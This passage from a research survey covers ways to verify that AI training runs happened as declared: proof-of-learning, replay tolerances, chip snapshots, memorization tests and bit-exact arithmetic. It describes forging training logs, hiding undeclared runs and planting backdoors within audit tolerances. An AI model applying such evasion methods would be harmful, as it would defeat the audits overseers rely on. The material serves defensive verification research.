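| Replaying the whole run with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A single step can be replayed almost perfectly, but the error grows over many steps, so a replay of the whole run is nearly useless as evidence about the weights. The protocol therefore restarts from a recorded checkpoint for each interval to keep the error small.

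Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that an auditor cannot reproduce an entire run. If every step adds independent noise, the number of paths that training might take grows exponentially with the number of steps. But if the arithmetic gives the same bits every time, training can take only one path, no matter how long the run is. Later systems have achieved this. PyTorch's deterministic operations fell well short of it in 2021. They slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and made no difference to ResNet-50's reproduction error.

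### Too tight or too loose

With checkpoints at every step, honest errors are around 0.001 and unrelated models are about 1 apart. Although these values are far apart, choosing a tolerance between them is difficult because an honest run has to pass every check. Suppose each honest interval has a 99.9% chance of passing, and the auditor checks five intervals in each of 200 epochs. The whole run then passes with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To avoid rejecting honest developers, the auditor has to set the tolerance near the largest rounding error of the entire run. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few training updates. At most steps, the honest error will be far below that limit, and a dishonest developer can exploit the gap.

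The tolerance also applies to each interval separately, so the permitted errors add up. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses a tolerance of 0.008 in one set of tests. After 125 intervals, the permitted errors total 1, which is the distance between two unrelated models. A log of 200 epochs has at least 200 intervals, so it can stay within the tolerance throughout and still end at weights that the declared training would never have produced.

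Fang and colleagues prove that for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because it depends on how the noise is distributed, and that changes with the weights, the settings, the hardware and the software. As a partial improvement, they propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the recorded update, g′ the replayed one and α a small constant. This also limits the angle between the two. With α = 0.1, they can differ in direction by less than 6 degrees. The auditor still has to choose α, and the right value again depends on the noise.

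### Forged logs that passed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind OPT) were the first to publish false logs that passed the check. Their successful method exploited slack in the tolerance. They also described altering the training data to reach the stolen weights directly, but neither they nor Fang and colleagues could get this to work.

Four people from the two Toronto-led papers, including Fang and Jia, replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They conceded that the protocol had weaknesses but disputed the experiments. Zhang's group had reported replay errors for honest logs that were about a tenth of those in the original paper. Fang and colleagues had seen errors that small only when they created and checked a log on the same machine, so they inferred that Zhang's group had done the same. They also objected that the forger had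 chosen the number of steps between checkpoints, which is for the auditor to decide. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the attack failed on the 100-class dataset. As a remedy, they recommended publishing hashes of the training data with a timestamp, instead of the data itself.

Differences between machines also help to explain the disappointing results with PyTorch's deterministic operations. These options are designed to make repeated runs on the same machine give the same result, but a replay on another machine may have to match the original bit for bit.

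In a 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues defeated this remedy with two new forgeries that work without the training data. The first passes even if the auditor replays every interval. It involves no training, and for each recorded interval it takes about as much computation as running the model forwards once. The second exploits the rule that the auditor checks the largest movements. In tests where the forger expected five checks per epoch, the false intervals went unnoticed unless the auditor made more than five. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested adding some random checks, which would help against the second forgery but not the first, since every interval in the first passes.

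Part of the problem is that the auditor replays each interval with whatever settings are recorded in the log, and the protocol cannot tell whether they are genuine. An auditor could reject implausible settings, which would stop the crudest forgeries. But Fang and colleagues conclude that no one can currently prove the protocol secure or insecure, because either proof depends on two unsolved problems. One is how to model the noise. The other is whether knowing a network's final weights makes it easier to find a different path of genuine training steps that takes less computation and ends at exactly the same weights.

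They searched for such a path but did not find one. They tried reordering the training data, but in the cases they plotted, no single example moved their model closer to the target. Inventing new data did not work either, because the changes that brought the weights closer tended to make the model worse at its task. A specially designed update rule reduced the distance, but a large gap remained even after as much computation as honest training uses. All the forgeries that passed therefore included steps that never took place, and a better tolerance might have exposed them. Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on cryptographic commitments, which would stop a thief from inventing a log afterward, though a developer could still commit to a false one.

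### A tolerance measured from honest runs

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to set a tighter tolerance by measuring how honest replays behave. Their protocol is for a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer publishes the initial model, the data and their order, the random seeds and all settings, which removes the freedom that the earlier forgers had used. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint every s steps and publishes a commitment to the checkpoints. A committee of auditors replays intervals that public randomness selects only after the commitment is published.

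The committee compares gradients instead of weights. After replaying an interval, it has two versions of the final weights, one recorded and one replayed, and it computes the gradient of the loss at both on the same batch. If the weights differ by a small amount Δ, the gradients differ by approximately

H · Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A difference in the weights therefore counts for more if it lies in a direction in which the loss curves steeply, and for less if the loss is nearly flat there.

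The committee sorts the differences by size and checks them at a series of percentiles from 1 to 100, each with its own limit, because a few large errors can disappear in a single distance computed over millions of weights. To set the limits, Su and colleagues ran honest replays on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and multiplied the largest differences they saw by three.

They tested how often honest work would fail using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the factor of three, limits taken from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000. With the factor, limits from one set-up usually worked in another, including on other GPUs. In the worst case, limits from a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on a dataset of general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would fail about one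 honest provider in four, so changing the dataset may require new measurements.

Su and colleagues then simulated four kinds of cheating, in which the provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in 16-bit precision while declaring 32-bit, or altered the input data. In each test they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the check caught all 200 without rejecting any honest ones. With one-step intervals, the average differences ranged from 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

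In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and tried to stay within them. It added a small push to the gradients so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer on a particular input. Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the targets for the language model Qwen3-4B and on all of them for the image classifier ResNet-152. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack, because in a related experiment all ten attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. When the provider had to stay within OVIG's limits, no attack succeeded at any interval length up to 2,000 steps.

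The success of the same attack depends heavily on the choice of measurement. With a tolerance on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, 60% of the attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded with one-step intervals, and all succeeded with intervals of ten steps or more. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from zero with one-step intervals to 100% with 2,000-step intervals.

These results are encouraging, but proof-of-learning also withstood the attacks its inventors tried. OVIG has no security proof either. Su and colleagues claim only to detect deviations that show up in the gradients, and they exclude tampering with the optimizer's internal state. The main cheating tests involved fine-tuning a small part of each model, which is a much smaller job than training a large model from scratch.

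Su and colleagues estimate that verification adds 14.3% to the computation for a modelled run of a million steps, with five auditors and replays of 5% of the intervals. The estimate assumes a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which takes 46.5 gibibytes of storage, compared with 90.6 tebibytes for saving every step.

At this rate, a provider who cheats in a single interval has a 95% chance of escaping, so OVIG relies on a deposit that the provider loses if caught. If the chance of detection is 5% and an honest provider fails 0.5% of the time, Su and colleagues' formula requires a penalty of about 21 times the private benefit of the deception, less the fee that the provider would also lose. Such a penalty may be workable for a fine-tuning job worth a few hundred dollars, but it would be much harder to enforce against a developer with billions at stake.

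### Error bounds for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by much of the same team, sets a separate tolerance for every operation in a network. It is designed for neural-network computation in general, but its tests cover only models that are already trained, so its value for checking training still has to be inferred.

TAO uses two kinds of tolerance. The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. When a computer adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ one after another, the rounding error of the sum cannot exceed

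γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This limit holds even if every rounding error points in the same direction. In practice, many of them cancel, and if the auditor accepts a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, γ falls to about 0.000015.

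The second kind comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much the results differed at every operation, and again multiplied these differences by three. For the language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

In TAO, two parties who disagree about a result divide the computation into parts, find the first part whose outputs differ by more than the measured tolerance, and divide that part again until a single operation remains. Both sides agree on that operation's inputs, so errors from earlier operations cannot affect the comparison. A theoretical limit settles the clearest cases, and a committee applies the measured tolerance to the rest. OpGuard also looks for the first difference, but it requires exact matches.

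An auditor who insists on a guaranteed limit makes cheating easier. In tests, Yao and colleagues altered intermediate results as much as each tolerance allowed in order to change a model's output. With the guaranteed limits, they succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, a language model from 2018, and up to 12.6% on Qwen3-8B. With the 99.93% limits, the highest success rate was 2.4%. With the measured tolerances, they never succeeded, and none of 1,000 honest inputs caused a dispute. But these tolerances were measured on four types of GPU, so they are not guaranteed to cover every honest machine.

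An auditor of training could use the same method inside a single replayed step, and might then find the false operation as well as the false interval. This would require limits for the backward pass and the optimizer too, and a record of their intermediate results.

### Claims that a tolerance can support

A tolerance-based check works best against false statements that affect much of a run. If a provider skipped a tenth of the batch in one interval out of five, 25 random replays would include at least one of those intervals more than 99% of the time, and OVIG's tests suggest that the resulting difference would be far above the limit. The same applies to an undeclared number format or a reused gradient. An auditor can therefore gain good evidence that the declared computation took place and followed the declared method. The settings must be fixed in advance, or at least be acceptable to the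 auditor, because otherwise the forgeries of 2022 remain possible. Even then, a replay, like a log, cannot rule out that other runs took place.

A few altered training examples are much harder to find. Random replays will probably miss the few steps they affect, and more replays help only if the change exceeds the tolerance. Replacing one picture in a batch of 128 typically changes the update by a few per cent at most. Jia and colleagues suggest a tolerance as large as a whole update, so such a change would pass even if the auditor replayed the entire run.

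OVIG's limits are much tighter, and they exposed altered inputs in every tampered interval. The gap between honest and dishonest results would be smaller for a large language model. An altered document of 1,000 tokens would make up only 0.05% of an OPT-175B batch. Large models also usually train in BF16, which rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely than the 32-bit format declared in OVIG's precision test. Rounding errors in honest runs would grow by less than that, because chips usually add up products in a more precise format, but the limits would still have to be looser. Since a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, an auditor who wants to rule one out cannot rely on this kind of tolerance, no matter how many steps the replay covers.

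## Training transcripts and false claims about training data

Proof-of-learning lets an auditor test the log that a developer hands over, but the developer may have hidden other runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes detecting hidden runs from records made by the chips themselves. The proposal is for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed with rival states.

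### Snapshots from the chips

A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the work at random moments, copies the shard to the developer's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The chip either keeps this hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

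Inspectors later visit a sample of the chips, check them for tampering and read out the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching shard and a training transcript that accounts for the shard. Shavit's transcript consists of the training data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are very unlikely to produce the same one. If the auditor verifies the transcript, they know what the chip was working on. Developers need transcripts for their small runs too, because an auditor cannot tell the size of a run from a shard alone.

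The formula for sampling steps also gives the number of inspections needed. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and spreads a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations over a year, which takes only about 314 of the chips. Shavit assumes each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days. Inspecting a random chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence of the run, and inspectors need about 770 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching it. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would need more than 24,000.

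Shavit rejected repeating whole runs to check the transcripts. A full replay would be expensive and subject to hardware noise, and it would expose the developer's secrets. The developer might also construct a false transcript that leads to the right shard. Exact arithmetic would remove the noise but leave the other problems.

A cheaper check would have to work even if the developer spent more on forging a transcript than on training the model. Shavit left this problem open but suggested some precautions. The developer could commit to the data and settings before training, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. Requiring every run to start from weights generated from a short seed would stop developers from reporting one long run as several short ones. The auditor could also keep some tests secret until the developer has handed over the transcript.

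Parts of the scheme already exist. Some chips can block firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Developers can also sign much of a transcript with existing software, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes. However, the paper's list of claims omits the intermediate checkpoints that an auditor needs for a partial replay.

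The snapshots themselves are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the scheme as requiring research and development. The firmware would have to find the weights in memory, where different programs store them in different places, and tell training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and newer ones may not withstand attacks by a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in one year in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations.

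### Tying the data to their order

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer can convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer provides a training transcript, which contains the full dataset, a series of checkpoints, and everything needed to repeat the training, such as code, settings and random seeds. The training between two checkpoints is called a segment.

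Some forgeries of proof-of-learning depend on choosing convenient initial weights, or on crafting training examples that push the weights in a desired direction. Choi and colleagues take both choices away from the developer. Before training, the developer hashes each example d₁ to dₙ, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result again:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

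where ‖ stands for joining. The seed s determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, and which examples the developer holds out from training for later tests. The number r allows the developer to try several seeds with the same data.

A forger who wants an example to move the weights in a chosen direction has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. Those weights depend on the order of the examples, which is set by a seed computed from the hashes of all of them, so the order isn't fixed until the forger has finished writing every example. Changing even one bit afterwards produces a new seed and a completely different order.

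The same property helps to expose a falsely declared dataset. If a developer trains on one dataset and declares a slightly different one, the order calculated from the declared data will be unrelated to the order the model actually saw. The auditor then needs a way to tell from the checkpoints whether the model was trained on the data in the calculated order.

### The memorization test

A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this for a text d and a checkpoint W as

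M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

The auditor calculates M at the checkpoints before and after a segment. If the segment included d, M should have risen more for d than for other texts.

The effect on any single text is noisy, so the auditor tests a sample of texts. To check the declared order, the auditor finds the median rise for texts from the whole dataset and counts how many of the segment's supposed texts exceed it. If the order is false, each text has an even chance of exceeding the median. If 70 out of 100 do, the order is very probably genuine, because chance alone would give such a result less than once in 10,000 tries.

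Choi and colleagues tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because EleutherAI, which developed them, had released the exact order of the training data. In GPT-2, memorization of each segment of the data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. A 1% sample of the data was enough to show the pattern, and sometimes 0.1% was enough. In the smallest Pythia model the effect weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but it was still clear in the largest. If that trend continues, the test should work better on today's much larger models, but the experiments do not establish this.

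Later research supports the idea that models retain traces of data order. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, says that early experiments found no effect of order on memorization, but better methods later confirmed one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that language models memorize more of the data that comes later in training, and that finer details of the order remain detectable.

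Telling whether a model saw one particular text is much harder. According to *Position*, attempts on Pythia models barely beat guessing, partly because the datasets are huge and the models see most texts only about once. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the auditor has the advantage of checkpoints from just before and just after the text was supposedly used, and of being able to pool thousands of texts. The test can support a claim about a segment, but it cannot settle whether a particular book was in that segment.

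### Data left out

A developer might claim to have trained on safety-related data but skip some of it to save money. To detect this, the auditor looks at how much memorization rose for the held-out texts and notes the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. Few of the texts that the model trained on should fall below that value. The auditor then calculates

λ = share of the segment's texts below the value / share of held-out texts below the value

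Suppose that after honest training, 1% of a segment's texts fall below the 10th percentile for held-out texts. Then λ is 1% / 10%, or 0.1. If the developer secretly skips half the segment's texts, those texts behave like held-out ones, so the share below the threshold becomes half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, and λ rises to 0.55. λ is a rough upper limit on the fraction skipped, here 55% when the true fraction is 50%.

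Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a GPT-2 training segment. With a 1% sample, λ consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training. A high λ is only a reason for suspicion, because it gives an upper bound on the omission and does not prove that there was one. The auditor has to replay the segment to confirm an omission.

The memorization test also helps detect splices. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs, the weights jumped at the join, as in proof-of-learning. A forger can hide the jump by inserting fake checkpoints that lead gradually from one model to the other, and can choose them so that the validation loss looks normal. But because these checkpoints were made by averaging two sets of weights rather than by training, they lacked the usual peaks of memorization.

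### Data added

The memorization test cannot find undeclared data, because the auditor cannot measure the model's loss on texts they do not have. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to a segment, the memorization results looked normal. The distance between the checkpoints revealed the addition, since extra training usually moves the weights further. That distance spiked visibly when they added either 50% more web text or 5% program code from GitHub, and replaying the segment produced different weights from the recorded ones.

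A developer could try to avoid the spike by removing as much declared data as they added, but λ would then reveal the omission. They could also avoid a spike by spreading the additions evenly over the run, because every segment would then be too long. The auditor therefore replays a few randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones, to learn how far honest training would have moved the weights.

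Choi and colleagues judge each replay by the distance between the replayed and recorded weights, divided by the average distance the two sets of weights moved during the segment. They assume that hardware noise is unavoidable, so the auditor has to choose a tolerance, which raises the same difficulties as in proof-of-learning.

The method's main weakness, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, is that a modest addition of data to a few segments would trigger none of the tests. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% of code that caused a spike amounted to about 25 million. The method therefore cannot detect most copyright violations or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor.

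Choi and colleagues list other gaps. A developer could edit the weights slightly by hand, or temporarily use a lower learning rate than declared to shrink a telltale spike. Combinations of attacks might defeat defences that work against each one alone. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model typically generates its own training examples during training, because nobody can fix the order of data that do not exist yet. If new data arrive in large batches, however, the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch.

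### What the checks cost

The headline figure for the overhead is 1.3% of the original training computation. It covers the new tests only. For each segment, the auditor needs the losses of four samples, each 1% of the segment's size: the segment's own texts at the checkpoints before and after, some held-out texts, and some texts from elsewhere in the dataset. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is

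4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying one takes an additional 5.6% of the original computation, more than four times as much as all the new tests together.

Checkpoints of large models also take up a lot of storage. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks for AI systems, puts the full training state of a model with a trillion weights at 15 terabytes, including 13.2 terabytes for the optimizer's state. Slides on the same benchmark from OpenSFS (2026), an organisation concerned with large file systems, give 18 terabytes. At 10 to 20 terabytes each, a thousand checkpoints occupy 10 to 20 petabytes.

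Developers of the largest models already write this much data routinely. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips should save its state every minute and a half, or 967 times a day, to limit the work lost in crashes, so a thousand checkpoints are about one day's output. Recovering from a crash requires only a recent checkpoint, but an auditor needs old ones kept until the inspection. Keeping every checkpoint from a 90-day run would take about 1.3 exabytes, so the developer has to discard most of them.

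If a developer keeps 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints of 15 terabytes each from a run of 100,000 steps, an auditor can replay any 100-step interval between checkpoints for 0.1% of the original computation. Keeping only 100 checkpoints cuts storage from 15 petabytes to 1.5, but lengthens each interval to 1,000 steps. An auditor who can repeat 1% of the run then gets one long replay instead of ten short ones. If a tenth of the run is false, in one continuous stretch, ten short replays have a 65% chance of hitting it, while one long replay has little more than a 10% chance. Rounding errors also have more steps in which to grow, so the tolerance has to be looser. Exact arithmetic would remove this last problem and let the developer recompute deleted checkpoints bit for bit.

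A compromise is possible because only a replay needs the optimizer's state. Running the memorization test and measuring the distances between checkpoints require only the weights, which take up 1.8 terabytes per checkpoint. A developer who keeps the full state at 100 checkpoints and only the weights at the other 900 needs about 3.1 petabytes. The auditor can then test memorization and measure distances on all 1,000 intervals, and can compare a replay from one full state to the next with the nine sets of weights saved in between.

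### Partial re-running between rival states

No transcript can establish by itself that a country has not carried out a forbidden training run, but two reports on international agreements use replays to support that claim. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a scheme in which a data centre's operator keeps a registry of everything its chips did, with a transcript for each training run, and inspectors replay samples. The inspectors add up the chip time that the confirmed work used. If too little time is left over for a forbidden run, the operator has complied. The argument covers only chips that the inspectors know about, so they also have to track where chips go.

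Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the spare operations for something else. Baker and colleagues describe similar tricks, such as declaring the same job twice or submitting code full of pointless operations that the chips never carried out.

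Baker's group divides the task of the replay into two conditions. The declared work must lead to the declared result, and producing a declaration that passes without doing that work must be infeasible in practice. Replays test the first condition. For the second, their report collects further checks, many from Choi and colleagues, but concludes that nobody knows which would be enough.

One attack in the report would defeat even a bitwise reproducible replay. A developer could hide finished weights inside the training data and write code that copies them into the model while appearing to train it. An auditor who ran that code on the same data would get exactly the same weights. As a defence, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to split the code into separate functions for the forward pass, backward pass and update. The auditor would run each one in isolation and replace the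 developer's backward pass with a version known to be correct.

Both reports, like Shavit, require computers that neither side can use to cheat or spy. In Baker and colleagues' version, the auditor supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. The auditor might not trust the type of chip the developer uses, especially if it comes from the developer's country. The developer could convert the code to run on other hardware, but with ordinary arithmetic the results would then match only approximately.

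Cryptography might one day make the trusted data centre unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still consider such proofs too computationally demanding for a full training run of a language model. They instead prove a finished model's loss on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations they tested took 131 seconds. The memorization test also needs only losses, so such a proof might let an auditor apply it without receiving the weights. The auditor would still have to see the sampled training texts.

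Replaying part of a run has not become a standard element of treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which four include some form of proof of training and seven include on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up registries of transcripts in less than a year, with no major technical obstacles. They estimate one to five years for partial re-running and give it a medium rating, meaning that it needs some innovation, but probably no more than 200 experts could supply in a year. These estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings.

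Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress on the open problems, which include detecting code and data designed to fool a replay. Even then, they consider monitoring from outside the chips most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would be tolerable. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready sooner.

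## Making different hardware produce identical results

Auditors rarely own the same machines as the developer, so they usually have to accept results that differ from the developer's within some tolerance. Researchers have found two ways to get identical bits on different hardware, which let the auditor compare hashes. The developer can log how its chips rounded certain numbers so that the auditor's chips can round them the same way, or it can train with arithmetic that gives the same result on any chip.

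Fixing the reduction order in software is not enough, because the chip's circuits determine part of that order. Most matrix arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs runs on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers. *Hawkeye* reports, from tests on chosen inputs, that a tensor core in the A100's generation adds eight products to the running total, cuts off the excess digits and then adds the next eight. In the H100's generation, it adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more binary digit during the addition.

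One remedy is to avoid tensor cores. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the GPU's ordinary cores, whose rounding follows a published standard, and fixed the order of every sum. In seven test cases, the matrix products were identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, while those from NVIDIA's library never matched on all three. But they tested only the computations for running a finished model. Tensor cores can also be ten times faster than ordinary ones.

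### A log of rounding decisions

Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders usually produce results that differ only in the last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer and auditor both calculate in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. The rounding removes most of the differences because it discards those last digits.

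The exceptions are values that fall almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. As a decimal example, suppose the chips calculate with six digits and round to three. The developer's chip gets 1.23501 and rounds up to 1.24, while the auditor's gets 1.23499 and rounds down to 1.23. Rounding has turned a difference of 0.00002 into 0.01, which affects every later calculation. To prevent this, the developer's program writes "up" in a log. When the auditor's program reaches the same value, it reads the entry and changes 1.23 to 1.24.

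Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the developer's chip gets 1.23001 and the auditor's gets 1.22999, both round to 1.23, but the developer has rounded down and the auditor up. An auditor who followed a "down" entry here would end up at 1.22. The developer's program therefore writes "ignore" if a value is within a set distance of the number it rounds to. This threshold is between a quarter and half of the gap between neighbouring numbers. With a gap of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.0025, the program records a direction for 1.23501, which is 0.00499 from 1.24, but not for 1.23001.

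The method works if the results from two chips always differ by less than both the gap and twice the threshold. Srivastava and colleagues found that this holds for standard network layers but did not prove it.

They tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. For every pair of GPU types, the developer's and auditor's models matched exactly. Without the log, the models diverged even though both sides rounded after each layer. Generating random numbers also required care, because PyTorch produced the same numbers on every GPU type they checked only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers.

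| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | about 25 | about 21 |

The times come from an unoptimised prototype. The baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so it may already use 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than 32-bit on many GPUs. If so, the slowdown compared with ordinary training would be greater than the table shows.

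Storage is the main limitation. Nobody can predict which entries the auditor will need, so the log has one for every number a layer outputs, although the auditor uses only about one in several million. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log grew by about 39 kilobytes per token. Training even this small model on the 300 billion tokens planned for OPT-175B would produce nearly 12 petabytes. In principle, a developer whose own machines repeat a run exactly could keep only checkpoints and regenerate the log for the intervals an auditor selects.

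A dishonest developer could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the auditor's GPU type could choose the rounding direction wherever the two GPUs disagree, and so pick from many slightly different models, all produced from the declared data and settings. In tests, changing the GPU type moved the weights less than a hundredth as far as changing the order of the data did. The researchers therefore argue that a developer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to later research.

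The published correction rule also lets the auditor's program follow a recorded rounding direction without checking that its own value is near the halfway point, so a false entry could shift almost any number by one unit in its last digit. An auditor should reject corrections to values that aren't near the halfway point, and should be suspicious of a step that needs thousands of them.

### Finding the first disputed step

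If the auditor and the developer end up with different weights, a third party has to decide who is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a blockchain procedure that lets a judge with little computing power do this.

Both sides hash their weights at regular intervals. They then combine these hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare the two hashes directly below the root. If the left hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the first half of the run; otherwise it is in the second half. Each further comparison halves the search, so 17 rounds are enough for 100,000 checkpoints. The search ends at the first checkpoint on which the parties disagree, and the judge replays only the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one. A developer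 who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

The procedure reduces the judge's work, but the auditor still has to replay the entire run to build a tree. Srivastava and colleagues imagine competing training services auditing each other. For the largest runs, the only organisations with enough chips may be the developer's rivals, and few developers would give them the data and weights.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a customer who hires two or more providers to do the same job. If the providers disagree, a referee, who may be the customer, identifies the wrong answer, as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee may accept a false result.

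Verde reduces the work on both sides. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple processor, which is too long to do after every step. The providers therefore save only N checkpoints at first. If there is a dispute, they rerun the first interval on which they disagree, this time saving N checkpoints within it, and repeat this until they reach a single step. In total they repeat

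1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the run, or about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100.

Verde then continues the search inside the disputed step. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next or where an input came from, the referee can settle this from the model's description and the earlier hashes. The referee has to run the operation only if the providers agree on its inputs but not on its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A provider cannot change its account between the two stages, because the hashes of the operations form a tree whose root is also the step's checkpoint hash.

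Verde uses RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, to add numbers in the same order on every chip. Arun and colleagues chose this over a rounding log because, they argue, nothing guarantees that rounding errors will stay within the extra digits of the wider format.

### Imitating the developer's chip

An auditor who knows exactly how the developer's chip rounds can imitate it in software. The developer then doesn't have to change the training arithmetic or keep a rounding log. *Hawkeye* takes this approach, reproducing tensor-core multiplication on an ordinary processor. It matched the hardware on all 100,000 randomly generated test products. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* extends the idea to a language model's entire forward pass, but not to training.

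Imitation is very slow. Hawkeye takes 40 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on a desktop processor. At that speed, a single processor would need about 30 years to do the arithmetic in one average training step of OPT-175B. This rules out replaying many steps, but a referee in a procedure like Verde's only has to check one operation. If that operation is a matrix product, a method like Hawkeye's might let the referee settle the dispute without owning the developer's type of GPU.

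### Sums that never round

Rhyner and colleagues published CertiSum in November 2026. It is designed for MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, and exploits the fact that most sums in this format need no rounding.

Each number in MXFP4 is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a power-of-two scale that it shares with 31 neighbours. Suppose all the numbers in two rows have the same scale. Ignoring the scale, every entry is a whole number of halves, from −12 to 12, and every product of two entries is a whole number of quarters, from −144 to 144, so adding up the products amounts to adding whole numbers.

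GPUs typically add up the products in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, which can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. If aₖ and bₖ are the entries of the two rows as whole numbers, the condition for an exact sum is

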